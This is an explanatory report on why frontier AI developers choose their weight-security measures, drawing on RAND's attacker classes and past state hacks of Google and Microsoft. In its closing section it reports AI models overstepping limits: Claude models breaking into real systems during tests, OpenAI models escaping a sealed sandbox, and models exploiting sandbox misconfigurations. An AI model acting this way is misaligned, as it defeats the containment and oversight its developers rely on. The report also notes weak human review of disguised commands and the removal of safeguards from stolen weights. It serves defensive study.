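# Why frontier AI developers choose the security measures they do

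## What AI developers protect, and from whom

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build such models, and each must decide how to protect them from theft. Security measures range from how employees log in to guards at data centres, and the choice of measures depends on what a thief would want and who the thief might be.

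### Model weights

A thief would most want the files that contain a model's weights. Weights are the very large collection of numbers that a company adjusts during training until the model turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs, such as answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers without the company's knowledge or consent.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thought this was harder to keep secret than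 the weights and could perhaps be worked out from them.

A stolen copy could also be more dangerous than the original. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and this training changes the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards therefore sit in the weights or in parts of the model closely tied to them. Whoever holds the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further) on harmful examples until it stops refusing, or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the research, describes both methods. It also covers attempts to make weights resist tampering, such as leaving harmful material out of the training data. This can work ten times better against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though the model may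 lose some useful abilities. Even so, researchers have shown that retraining can disable safeguards, and nobody can yet reliably measure how well a given safeguard would withstand tampering.

A company cannot undo the theft of a model. The closest comparison is with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model from their pages, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. If a thief never publishes the stolen model, there is no web page to take down. And if the developer later discovers a flaw in the model, it can fix its own copy but not the stolen ones.

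The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The small number of known cases offers little reassurance, because the best attackers stay hidden. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

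### Theft and misuse

Stealing a model's weights is a different problem from misusing the public product, even if both can lead to the same harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack is using a model that runs on the company's computers, through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the company can update its filters, revoke the user's access, monitor requests or shut the system down. The company can't do any of this to a stolen copy on someone else's machine. Refusal training and account bans address misuse but don't help once the weights have been stolen.

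Theft of a model's weights and misuse of the public product overlap. An outsider can ask the product many questions and train another model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. A carefully written prompt might also cause the company's systems to run an attacker's code. RAND counts both as ways of getting at the weights, but its study excludes ordinary misuse of a legitimate API.

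Model weights are easier to guard than most other secrets worth stealing. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and somebody may notice, and most employees can use a model without being able to read the weight file. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stealing weights with stealing research know-how of this kind. Stolen weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen training method may be worth more over several generations of models, but only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. None of this applies to models that anyone can already download, which RAND leaves aside.

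### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides a vocabulary for the rest of the subject. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They drew on these interviews and the literature to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could bring an attacker closer to obtaining the weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets of some kind.

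The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing employees' credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, access to isolated networks or private communications, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and bribing, extorting or planting staff. RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A company that protects its main copy of the weights well can still lose them through a second copy on a less secure server.

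Attackers' capabilities vary greatly, so RAND sorts their operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that could probably stop operations in that class.

| Class | Rough size of one operation | Example | Matching level, and one measure RAND lists there |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: a second proof of identity at login |
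| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | SL2: weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access | A disgruntled employee | SL3: approval by more than one person for sensitive access |
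| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | SL4: hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state values most | SL5: storage on a completely isolated network |

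The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have all the measures from SL1 and SL2. The steps between levels are uneven, with the attacker's budget growing a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5. OC3 includes both criminal gangs and unhappy researchers, who have little in common. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

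RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A company that promises to withstand "state-backed attackers" therefore commits to little unless it specifies which kind of operation it means. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach.

### How to read the odds

For every attack vector and every class of attacker, RAND gives a score from 1 to 5 for the chance of success. A score of 1 stands for a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 for 20 to 40 per cent, 3 for 40 to 60, 4 for 60 to 80, and 5 for anything above that. Two of the rows look like this:

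| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks (ones with no outside connection) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

On these figures, an amateur with $1,000 has a roughly even chance of tricking someone into letting them in, and a criminal gang will nearly always succeed. Cutting a network off from the outside world helps a great deal against attackers up to OC4, but it fails more often than not against a top-priority state operation.

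Each of RAND's scores is for one operation against one hypothetical target, an average technology company with only SL1 defences plus whatever particular defence the attack is designed to beat (in the second row, the air gap). An operation succeeds if it makes a real step towards the weights, even though several more steps may remain. These scores are therefore not the odds that a frontier company loses its weights.

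These last two points have opposite effects on the chance of theft. If a theft requires three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, it succeeds about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But if an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of crossing an air gap and makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). Real attempts are not independent, because both attacker and defender learn from failed attacks. Estimating the probability of theft from RAND's table requires adding many assumptions.

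RAND uses the scores mainly to sort defences into levels. It generally places a measure at the lowest level where the matching attacker scores above 1 on the attack that the measure defends against. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so a formal programme against insider threats first appears at SL3. RAND also adjusted the lists over several rounds of discussion with the experts. The scores are rounded summaries of the opinions of these experts, who agreed far more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5.

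RAND says its 2024 lists of security measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that security teams should use them to inform their own decisions. In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, RAND concluded that a compliance regime needs leadership with institutional capacity, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. The 2024 lists could help in writing the requirements, but they don't provide the other three. Because the lists include no way to verify compliance, a company that claims to be "at SL3" is reporting its own judgement unless somebody else has checked.

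### Frontier safety policies

RAND does not say which models need which level, so companies decide for themselves. Many do so in a frontier safety policy, a set of published rules for assessing and responding to severe risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025, eleven of which covered the security of weights.

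Most of these policies use a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must provide stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tests its models for this ability during development and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, or comes close, the company should tighten security to protect the weights from theft and add safeguards against misuse of the product. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting a release when such measures are not ready, and eight set conditions for halting development.

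The security side of such a rule usually names attackers, as in Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, in force since May 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic counted criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees among those attackers, but included state programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques. This is roughly OC3 in RAND's terms. The same paper criticises Anthropic for describing only vaguely the resources it would devote to containment and for setting no measurable target for the protection itself.

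The criticism is fair, but it is hard to see what the measurable target would be. A company can count its locked doors and trained staff. It can also hire people to attack its systems. If they get in, it has found a weakness, but their failure would not rule one out. RAND assumes that states have methods security experts have never seen. Its interviewees disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Years without a known theft would not prove that a company's security was adequate either, because many of the most advanced operations stay secret.

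Developers must therefore spend money and accept inconvenience for a set of security measures that nobody can prove sufficient in advance. They give two main reasons for choosing a measure: it has long been used to defend email and cloud services against foreign states, and other AI companies have promised it or already apply it.

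## What companies learned from defending email and cloud services against foreign states

When a developer says that a measure has long been used against foreign states, that claim rests mostly on the experience of a few large technology firms, above all Google and Microsoft. Hackers linked to foreign governments broke into both, and both changed how they work as a result. Both also sell security products, so their accounts of their own recoveries deserve some caution. A US government board investigated one of the worst breaches, which provides an outside check on the company's account.

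### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that hackers operating from China had entered its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) made the attack public on 12 January and reported similar attacks on at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals. Security researchers named the campaign Operation Aurora. Victims rarely discussed such attacks at the time, and Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, later argued that going public had allowed others to come forward, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacking Google* (2022).

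Google believed that the hackers mainly wanted to read the Gmail of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had mostly failed. They reached two accounts and saw only subject lines and details such as the date the account was opened. But the investigation also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of activists in China, Europe and the United States without breaking into Google. Most likely they had tricked the activists into giving up their passwords or put malware on their computers. Activists told a reporter that this had been going on for much longer (Branigan 2010, *Accounts invaded, computers infected*). Google therefore had two problems that needed different fixes. Its corporate network was weak, and anyone with a user's password could impersonate that user.

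The group behind Aurora also targeted login systems. Google's investigators later described this to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that studied major cyber incidents. According to the Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the hackers looked for the systems' source code, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the cryptographic keys behind login cookies. Anyone with those keys can log in to accounts without a password.

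The hackers used an ordinary method to get in. Dave Girouard, then head of Google's business products, wrote in *Keeping your data safe* (2010) that they had infected personal computers with malicious software, and stressed that customers' cloud data appeared to be safe. One infected computer was so useful to an attacker because companies relied on a firewall to keep strangers out and trusted whoever was inside. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) notes that an attacker who gets past the perimeter has fairly easy access to the company's internal network.

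Google responded by no longer trusting its office network. It called the project BeyondCorp, and the industry calls such designs zero trust (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019, *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*). The Review Board lists zero trust among the changes Google made after Aurora. Aurora was probably not the only cause. Ward also says that phones and cloud services had made it hard to tell where the network's perimeter was.

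### How zero trust decides a request

Google keeps an inventory of its employees' devices, which draws on more than 15 data sources and receives about three million changes a day. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explains how a program uses this inventory to assign every device a trust tier before anyone requests access. A laptop might need an encrypted disk, the latest security patches and consistent records to reach a high tier. Every internal application requires a minimum tier.

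Suppose an engineer now wants to open an internal tool. Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp Part III*, describe the path that the request takes:

1. The request goes to an access proxy, a server that stands in front of the company's internal applications. It takes this route from an office desk and from a café alike.
2. The proxy identifies the laptop, which holds a certificate and a matching secret key, preferably inside a protected chip. The laptop proves that it has the key without revealing it. This only establishes which laptop it is. As Google (2019) explained, a separate system decides how far to trust the machine.
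3. The proxy identifies the engineer through Google's login service. For some tools the rules also require a fresh second proof of identity.
4. An access control engine compares the request with the company's rules. Some apply everywhere, such as a ban on submitting source code from low-tier devices. Others belong to one application, such as a list of the groups that may use it. The engine takes the rules in order, and the first one that matches settles the answer, yes or no.
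5. After a yes, the proxy strips out the engineer's login credential and forwards the request over an encrypted connection on which both ends prove their identity. A hacker who has taken over the tool therefore cannot collect credentials there and reuse them. The tool can still apply finer rules of its own, for example about who may edit a particular record.
6. The proxy logs the user, the device and the information needed to reconstruct the decision.

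A thief who has the engineer's password but no registered laptop can't get into the company's applications. Malware on the engineer's own laptop is harder to deal with. If antivirus software reports the infection, the laptop's tier drops and it may reach only the services that repair it. If nobody notices, the malware can do whatever the engineer could do from that laptop. Zero trust still keeps it out of the company's other applications, but doesn't prevent it from stealing anything the engineer is allowed to open.

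Central control also lets a company react quickly. When Google learned of a flaw in plugins that came with its Chrome browser, it wrote a rule that sent every out-of-date browser to a page of update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

The change took years of tedious work. Google first copied its old network rules into the new system, then simulated the new policy on real traffic to see what would break. It found that some services it had supposedly shut down were still running. A typing error in the inventory, or a part swapped during a repair, could lock an employee out. Some applications needed exceptions, and Google gave each one an owner and an expiry date. Osborn and colleagues acknowledge that employees found it increasingly hard to learn why the system had denied them access.

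In July 2026 Google announced a successor. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) argues that permission to use a whole application is too broad now that AI agents work inside companies and attackers can exploit a stolen credential at machine speed. The new design checks permission separately for each action and each piece of data. The paper reports better detection of abuse in early deployments but gives no figures.

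### Phishing and security keys

BeyondCorp did not protect the activists, because people use Gmail from any computer. Google cannot require them to use a registered laptop, so a stolen password may be all a hacker needs.

Google first responded by warning the people at risk. In June 2012 it began displaying a warning to users it believed state-backed hackers were targeting. The warning does not mean that the hackers got in. Google doesn't explain how it detects the targeting, because the explanation would help the hackers, and it later began sending warnings in batches for the same reason. By its own count, Google warned more than 12,000 people in 149 countries between July and September 2019. Over 90 per cent of them had received emails designed to capture their login details.

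Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of phishing emails, according to Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*. That is good protection against ordinary crime, but a government that wants one person's mail can keep rewriting its message until a version gets through. In March 2016 Russian military intelligence sent John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, an email that looked like a security alert from Google. According to the US indictment of the officers involved, they then stole more than 50,000 of his emails.

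A second proof of identity helps, but attackers can get around the common kinds. If a user must type a password and a six-digit code from a phone, a fake login page can collect both and enter them on the real page seconds later. This works because the code shows that the user has the phone but not which page the user typed it into.

A security key, a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone, fixes this weakness. When the user registers it with Google, the key creates a pair of matching numbers, one public and one private, that work only for Google's web address. Google stores the public number, and the private number stays in the device. At each later login, Google sends a new random number. The browser adds the address of the page that is actually open, and the key signs the two together with the private number. Google then uses the public number to check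 the signature, and checks that the address is its own.

If a user lands on a perfect copy of Google's login page at an address one letter off, the hacker can fetch a random number from Google and pass it along. But the browser reports the fake page's address to the key, which has no private number for that address and so doesn't sign the random number. Even if the key did sign, Google would reject the signature because it would cover the wrong address. The login therefore fails even when the user is completely fooled, which staff training can't guarantee.

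Google has published results that fit this reasoning. In May 2019 Kurt Thomas and Angelika Moscicki of Google reported on a year-long study of account hijacking that the company conducted with researchers at two American universities. A code sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 per cent of attacks aimed at a particular person. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 99 per cent of the bulk attacks and 90 per cent of the targeted ones. Nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. The figures do not separate state-backed hackers from other attackers who target particular people.

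A second result comes from Google, which made security keys compulsory for its own staff in early 2017. In July 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. Google could count only the break-ins it found, but its claim is easier to believe than most in this field because there is a clear technical reason why security keys would prevent phishing.

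Google's Advanced Protection Program, launched in October 2017, offers the same defence to journalists, activists, campaign staff and anyone else who expects to be targeted. Members log in with a security key or, more recently, a passkey, which does the same job using a phone or computer. The programme also restricts which outside apps may read a member's mail and files, and adds checks that can delay account recovery by days. These restrictions and checks are needed because a hacker who can't get past the login page will try other methods, such as offering a harmless-looking app that requests access to the mailbox, or posing as a locked-out user who needs help. In 2020 Google said it had not yet seen a member successfully phished, even among those targeted repeatedly.

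A security key protects the login and little else. The service then needs some way to remember that the user has logged in, and hackers attacked this step at Microsoft in 2023.

### The stolen signing key

When a user logs in, an email service gives the user's browser a temporary token, a piece of data that the browser sends with each request so that the user does not have to log in again for every message. The service signs its tokens with a secret signing key and treats a valid signature as proof that it issued the token. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts.

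The Review Board found that in May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to enter Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. They read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several sources link the group to the Chinese government, and the intrusion came just before the US secretary of state travelled to Beijing.

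This worked only because Microsoft had made several mistakes. It had created the key in 2016, for consumer accounts, and meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether after this process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. A consumer key also should not have given access to a government department's email. But Microsoft had begun to list its consumer and business keys in one place, as customers had requested, without properly updating the software that had to distinguish them. Because of that flaw, the seven-year-old key could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

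The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed. The department's security team saw anomalies in its mail systems on 15 June, and the next day a home-made alert for unusual mailbox access, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, and few if any of the other victims had bought that licence. When the Commerce Department learned that it was also a victim, it could not review what Storm-0558 had done, because Microsoft had never collected that log for it. Microsoft cancelled the key in late June and almost immediately saw Storm-0558 fall back on phishing to try to regain access to the same mailboxes.

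Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft worked through 46 hypotheses, including one that involved a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its software fails. It soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key and told the Board so in November, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024. Microsoft also suspects a connection with an earlier break-in, though it has no direct evidence that this led to the key. After buying Affirmed Networks in 2020, it gave one of Affirmed's engineers access to its corporate network from a laptop that Storm-0558 had already compromised.

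The Board judged that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. That is harsh language for an official report, and hindsight makes any chain of errors look avoidable. What makes the verdict persuasive is the comparison with Microsoft's competitors. Google's analysts had connected Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, which was hunting for login keys back in 2009. The Board found that the other big cloud providers had worked on this threat since then:

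- Google records tokens in a database when it issues them, wherever it can, so a forged token has no matching entry. It also replaces signing keys automatically where possible, and it shortened the life of tokens that it cannot check this way.
- Amazon gives each user or role separate keys, and a signature on one request can authorise only that same action.
- Oracle requires a separate pair of keys for each customer, so that one theft would not expose all of them.

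The Board recommended these methods to every provider, along with isolated storage for keys and tokens tied to a single session. At least one major provider already used each method on its list, and each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion. The Board conceded that some methods have limits. For example, a database of tokens cannot protect outside services that rely on a provider's login system, and special hardware for storing keys may not handle the largest workloads. The Board also wanted providers to give customers access logs at no extra charge and to keep the logs for at least six months.

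By early July 2023 Microsoft had fixed the flaw, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. In November it announced a much larger programme, the Secure Future Initiative.

### Midnight Blizzard and the Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had only just started the new programme when it found that another state had broken into its network. In January 2024 it disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The US government attributes the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In March Microsoft added that the group had also reached source code and internal systems.

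The hackers used a far simpler method than forging tokens. According to Microsoft, they tried common passwords on many accounts until one worked. It belonged to an old test account that didn't require a second proof of identity, which they used to take control of an old test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems. Microsoft had left the account open to password guessing even as it investigated whether someone had broken its cryptography with a quantum computer. The Review Board had already done most of its work on Storm-0558 and did not investigate this attack, but it cited the case as a sign that Microsoft still did not give security enough priority.

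Microsoft is trying to prove otherwise with its Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months and called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected an earlier version of that claim because Microsoft had not halted development of its main products, as it had for a security drive in 2002. The Cyber Safety Review Board had suggested that Microsoft consider temporarily prioritizing security over new features. Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board, was more favorable than Thurrott, and in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) he credited Microsoft with a significant effort to remove old technology and improve its basic security.

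The latest results date from July 2026. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the fourth in the series, counts three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as showing significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Login methods that resist phishing cover 99.97 per cent of combinations of user and device.
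- Microsoft has shut down 1.4 million unused apps, the sort of leftover that helped Midnight Blizzard.
- It has closed public access to more than 732,000 resources on its network.
- It has added more than 100 new methods of detecting intruders in a year, for a total of over 350.

These are impressive numbers for a company of Microsoft's size, and the first two relate directly to how Midnight Blizzard got in. But Microsoft produced the figures itself, and they measure only how widely it has installed its defences. The remaining 0.03 per cent would be 300 gaps for every million combinations of user and device, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one account. The Board had recommended that the US cybersecurity agency check every year which of the Board's proposed practices the major providers follow, and publish the results.

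Frontier AI developers now use many of the same controls to protect model weights. The table lists each control with the weakness it addresses.

| Case | Lesson | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009 | One infected computer can expose a whole trusted network | Zero trust: check the user and the device at every request |
| Phishing of Gmail users | People will type passwords and codes into a good fake | Security keys that sign only for the real web address |
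| Storm-0558, the theft | One old signing key can open almost every mailbox | Automatic replacement of keys, isolated key storage, separate keys for each customer, a record of tokens issued |
| Storm-0558, the discovery | Victims cannot investigate what nobody logged | Access logs for every customer at no extra charge |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2024 | Hackers look for the account that everyone forgot | Phishing-resistant login on every account, removal of unused accounts and apps |

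## How those defences are applied to model weights

Google trains and stores its AI models on its own infrastructure, so the security teams that defend its other products defend the models too. Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and runs no email service, took most of its methods from companies with longer experience of serious attacks. Both companies have published enough to show which controls they use and, in part, where those controls came from.

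### What the companies have published

Google DeepMind answered questions from the British government before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) covers zero trust, round-the-clock monitoring, an insider threat team and several teams that simulate attacks. It also mentions the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a general approach to securing AI systems that Google had recently introduced for companies and public bodies.

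Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April version of the company's frontier safety policy, gives SAIF's six elements: strong security foundations, detection and response, automated defences, consistent controls across platforms, controls that adapt to new threats, and risk assessments that cover a system from end to end. Nobody could configure a server from this list, and nearly all of it would suit any large computer system. The policy is more concrete about "Security Level 2+". This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. The additions may include:

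- teams that deal only with insider risk
- background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- a search of the training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, or isolated environments, for processing any input that Google does not trust
- simulated attacks that imitate well-resourced hackers
- an active hunt for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour.

Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not RAND's specific measures, and it expects its own measures to change a good deal. It recommends Level 2+ for models that could severely increase the harm from unconventional weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends Level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and Level 4 for models that could fully automate it.

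In its first detailed statement, *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), Anthropic urged all AI laboratories to adopt two-party authorisation and secure software development, which it was then introducing itself. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company met its ASL-3 Security Standard for the release of Claude Opus 4. It had added more than 100 controls, and 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, above the 5 per cent minimum it had expected to need.

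The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) highlights ten controls for protecting model weights, and the August edition lists the same ten. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August edition attaches caveats to six of them, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and does not identify the six. Hiding weak points from thieves is reasonable, but the redactions also prevent readers of the public list from knowing which controls work as described.

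METR found that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all cover weight security in their frontier safety policies. OpenAI requires appropriate security controls during development for any model that reaches its "High" threshold, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Microsoft rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical and chooses protections based on the rating. Amazon applies safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, and Meta commits to stopping development if it cannot reduce a critical risk.

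The table compares what Google and Anthropic have said about each control. A dash means only that the company did not name the control in these documents.

| Control | Attack it addresses | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero trust | An intruder on one computer reaches all the others | In use | Uses many of its parts |
| Two-party authorisation | One stolen account or dishonest employee is enough | Level 3, in outline | In use |
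| Approved software only | Malware runs on a staff laptop | – | In use |
| Change management | Someone slips malicious code into the company's software | – | In use |
| Sandboxes | A harmful file takes over the machine that opens it | Option at Level 2+ | In use for AI workloads |
| Insider-risk team | An employee steals or leaks the weights | In use | – |
| Round-the-clock detection | An intruder goes unnoticed | In use | Central logs and automatic alerts |
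| Attack simulation | A hacker finds a weakness before the company does | In use | In use |
| Egress limits | A thief copies very large files | Level 3, in outline | In use |

### Who can reach the weights

Google DeepMind told the British government that Google had been the first to introduce zero trust at scale, but did not explain how the system treats weight files in particular. Anthropic does not use the term in its list of ten controls, though about half of them do the same work. Suppose a hacker wants to reach the weights through an engineer's account:

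- A fake login page gains the hacker nothing, because the engineer uses a security key that works only on the real site.
- A stolen password does not work from the hacker's computer. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights.
- A stolen token soon expires, because cloud accounts with special privileges must log in again every hour.
- Even within that hour, Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so the hacker can't use the token from a server elsewhere.
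- A break-in at a less important system doesn't lead straight to the weights, because Anthropic separates its networks by sensitivity.

Anthropic's rule about network locations makes location only one of several conditions for access, so despite the resemblance, it is not a return to the trusted office network that Google abandoned after Operation Aurora. Anthropic can be strict because few people need to handle the weight files.

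Anthropic now applies the same checks between machines. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security drive and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

None of this stops a hacker who controls an engineer's laptop, or an engineer who steals the weights. Two-party authorisation addresses both. Under the system that Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and asks a second person to approve the request there and then. The permission expires automatically. This makes a single stolen account less likely to expose the weights and leaves the security team with fewer open sessions to watch.

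The idea of requiring two people for access is much older than computing. Anthropic compares it to a vault that opens only with two keys held by two people, and cites similar rules in manufacturing, food, medical devices and finance. Google lists measures "to prevent unilateral access" among those it may add at Level 3, and RAND includes such measures at SL3.

However, the second person has to pay attention. Anthropic has a similar check for its coding agent, Claude Code, which usually asks an employee to approve unfamiliar commands before running them. According to the February Risk Report, these reviews seem weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop looking closely. Requests for weights are rarer and more serious, which should help, but a colleague who has approved many honest requests may not check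 the next one carefully.

Nor can anyone approve each reading of the weights by the servers that answer users' questions, because those servers must read them all day. During the 2026 drive Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. This was useful because a hacker who takes over such an account needs no colleague's approval.

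### What software can run

Aurora began with malware on personal computers. Ordinary antivirus software looks for programs that it recognises as harmful, so a new one may get past it. Binary allowlisting instead lets a staff computer run only programs that the company has approved in advance. This restriction applies whether a program arrives by email, on a memory stick or through a website.

Anthropic claims only that its list of approved programs, together with software that watches for suspicious behaviour, blocks "less sophisticated malware". That limited claim is appropriate, because a skilled attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved program, such as a web browser, without installing anything. AI researchers also write and run new code all day. If the company approves the program that runs Python code, the list will usually not stop a harmful Python script.

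Change management protects the software the company writes itself, because an attacker who can alter the code protecting the weights doesn't have to break through that protection. For the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, gives named teams responsibility for critical parts, and makes programmers sign every change cryptographically. It also checks signatures when it turns source code into finished software, following SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). If someone swaps the finished program for another, the signature no longer matches.

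Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes. This saves time and avoids the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. But an attacker could buy access to Claude and test versions of a malicious change until it missed the problem. That version might still fail the real review, where Claude may have different instructions, but attackers can rarely practise on a human reviewer this way. More sensitive changes still need careful human review.

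Some of these methods spread because of a state attack. In 2021, five months after the discovery that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden signed an executive order that made secure development a condition of selling software to the US federal government. Anthropic credits the order with pushing the industry to invest heavily, though its post does not mention the attack.

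Sandboxing protects a company when it has to open material it cannot trust, such as a user's document or a web page. The program that reads the material runs in an isolated environment with little access to anything else. If the material exploits a flaw in the program, the attacker controls only the sandbox and must find a second flaw to get out. Email services and browsers need the same protection because they also open untrusted material.

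AI companies now also use sandboxes to contain the models themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An outside tester had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic also recounts a more worrying case, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a properly sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also restricts these models' internet access and monitors most uses of them, including every internal use that involves tools.

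Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on a single layer of defence. It added a program that detects an attempt to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes and used unreleased models to look for weaknesses in them. A review of recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had exploited within the sandbox.

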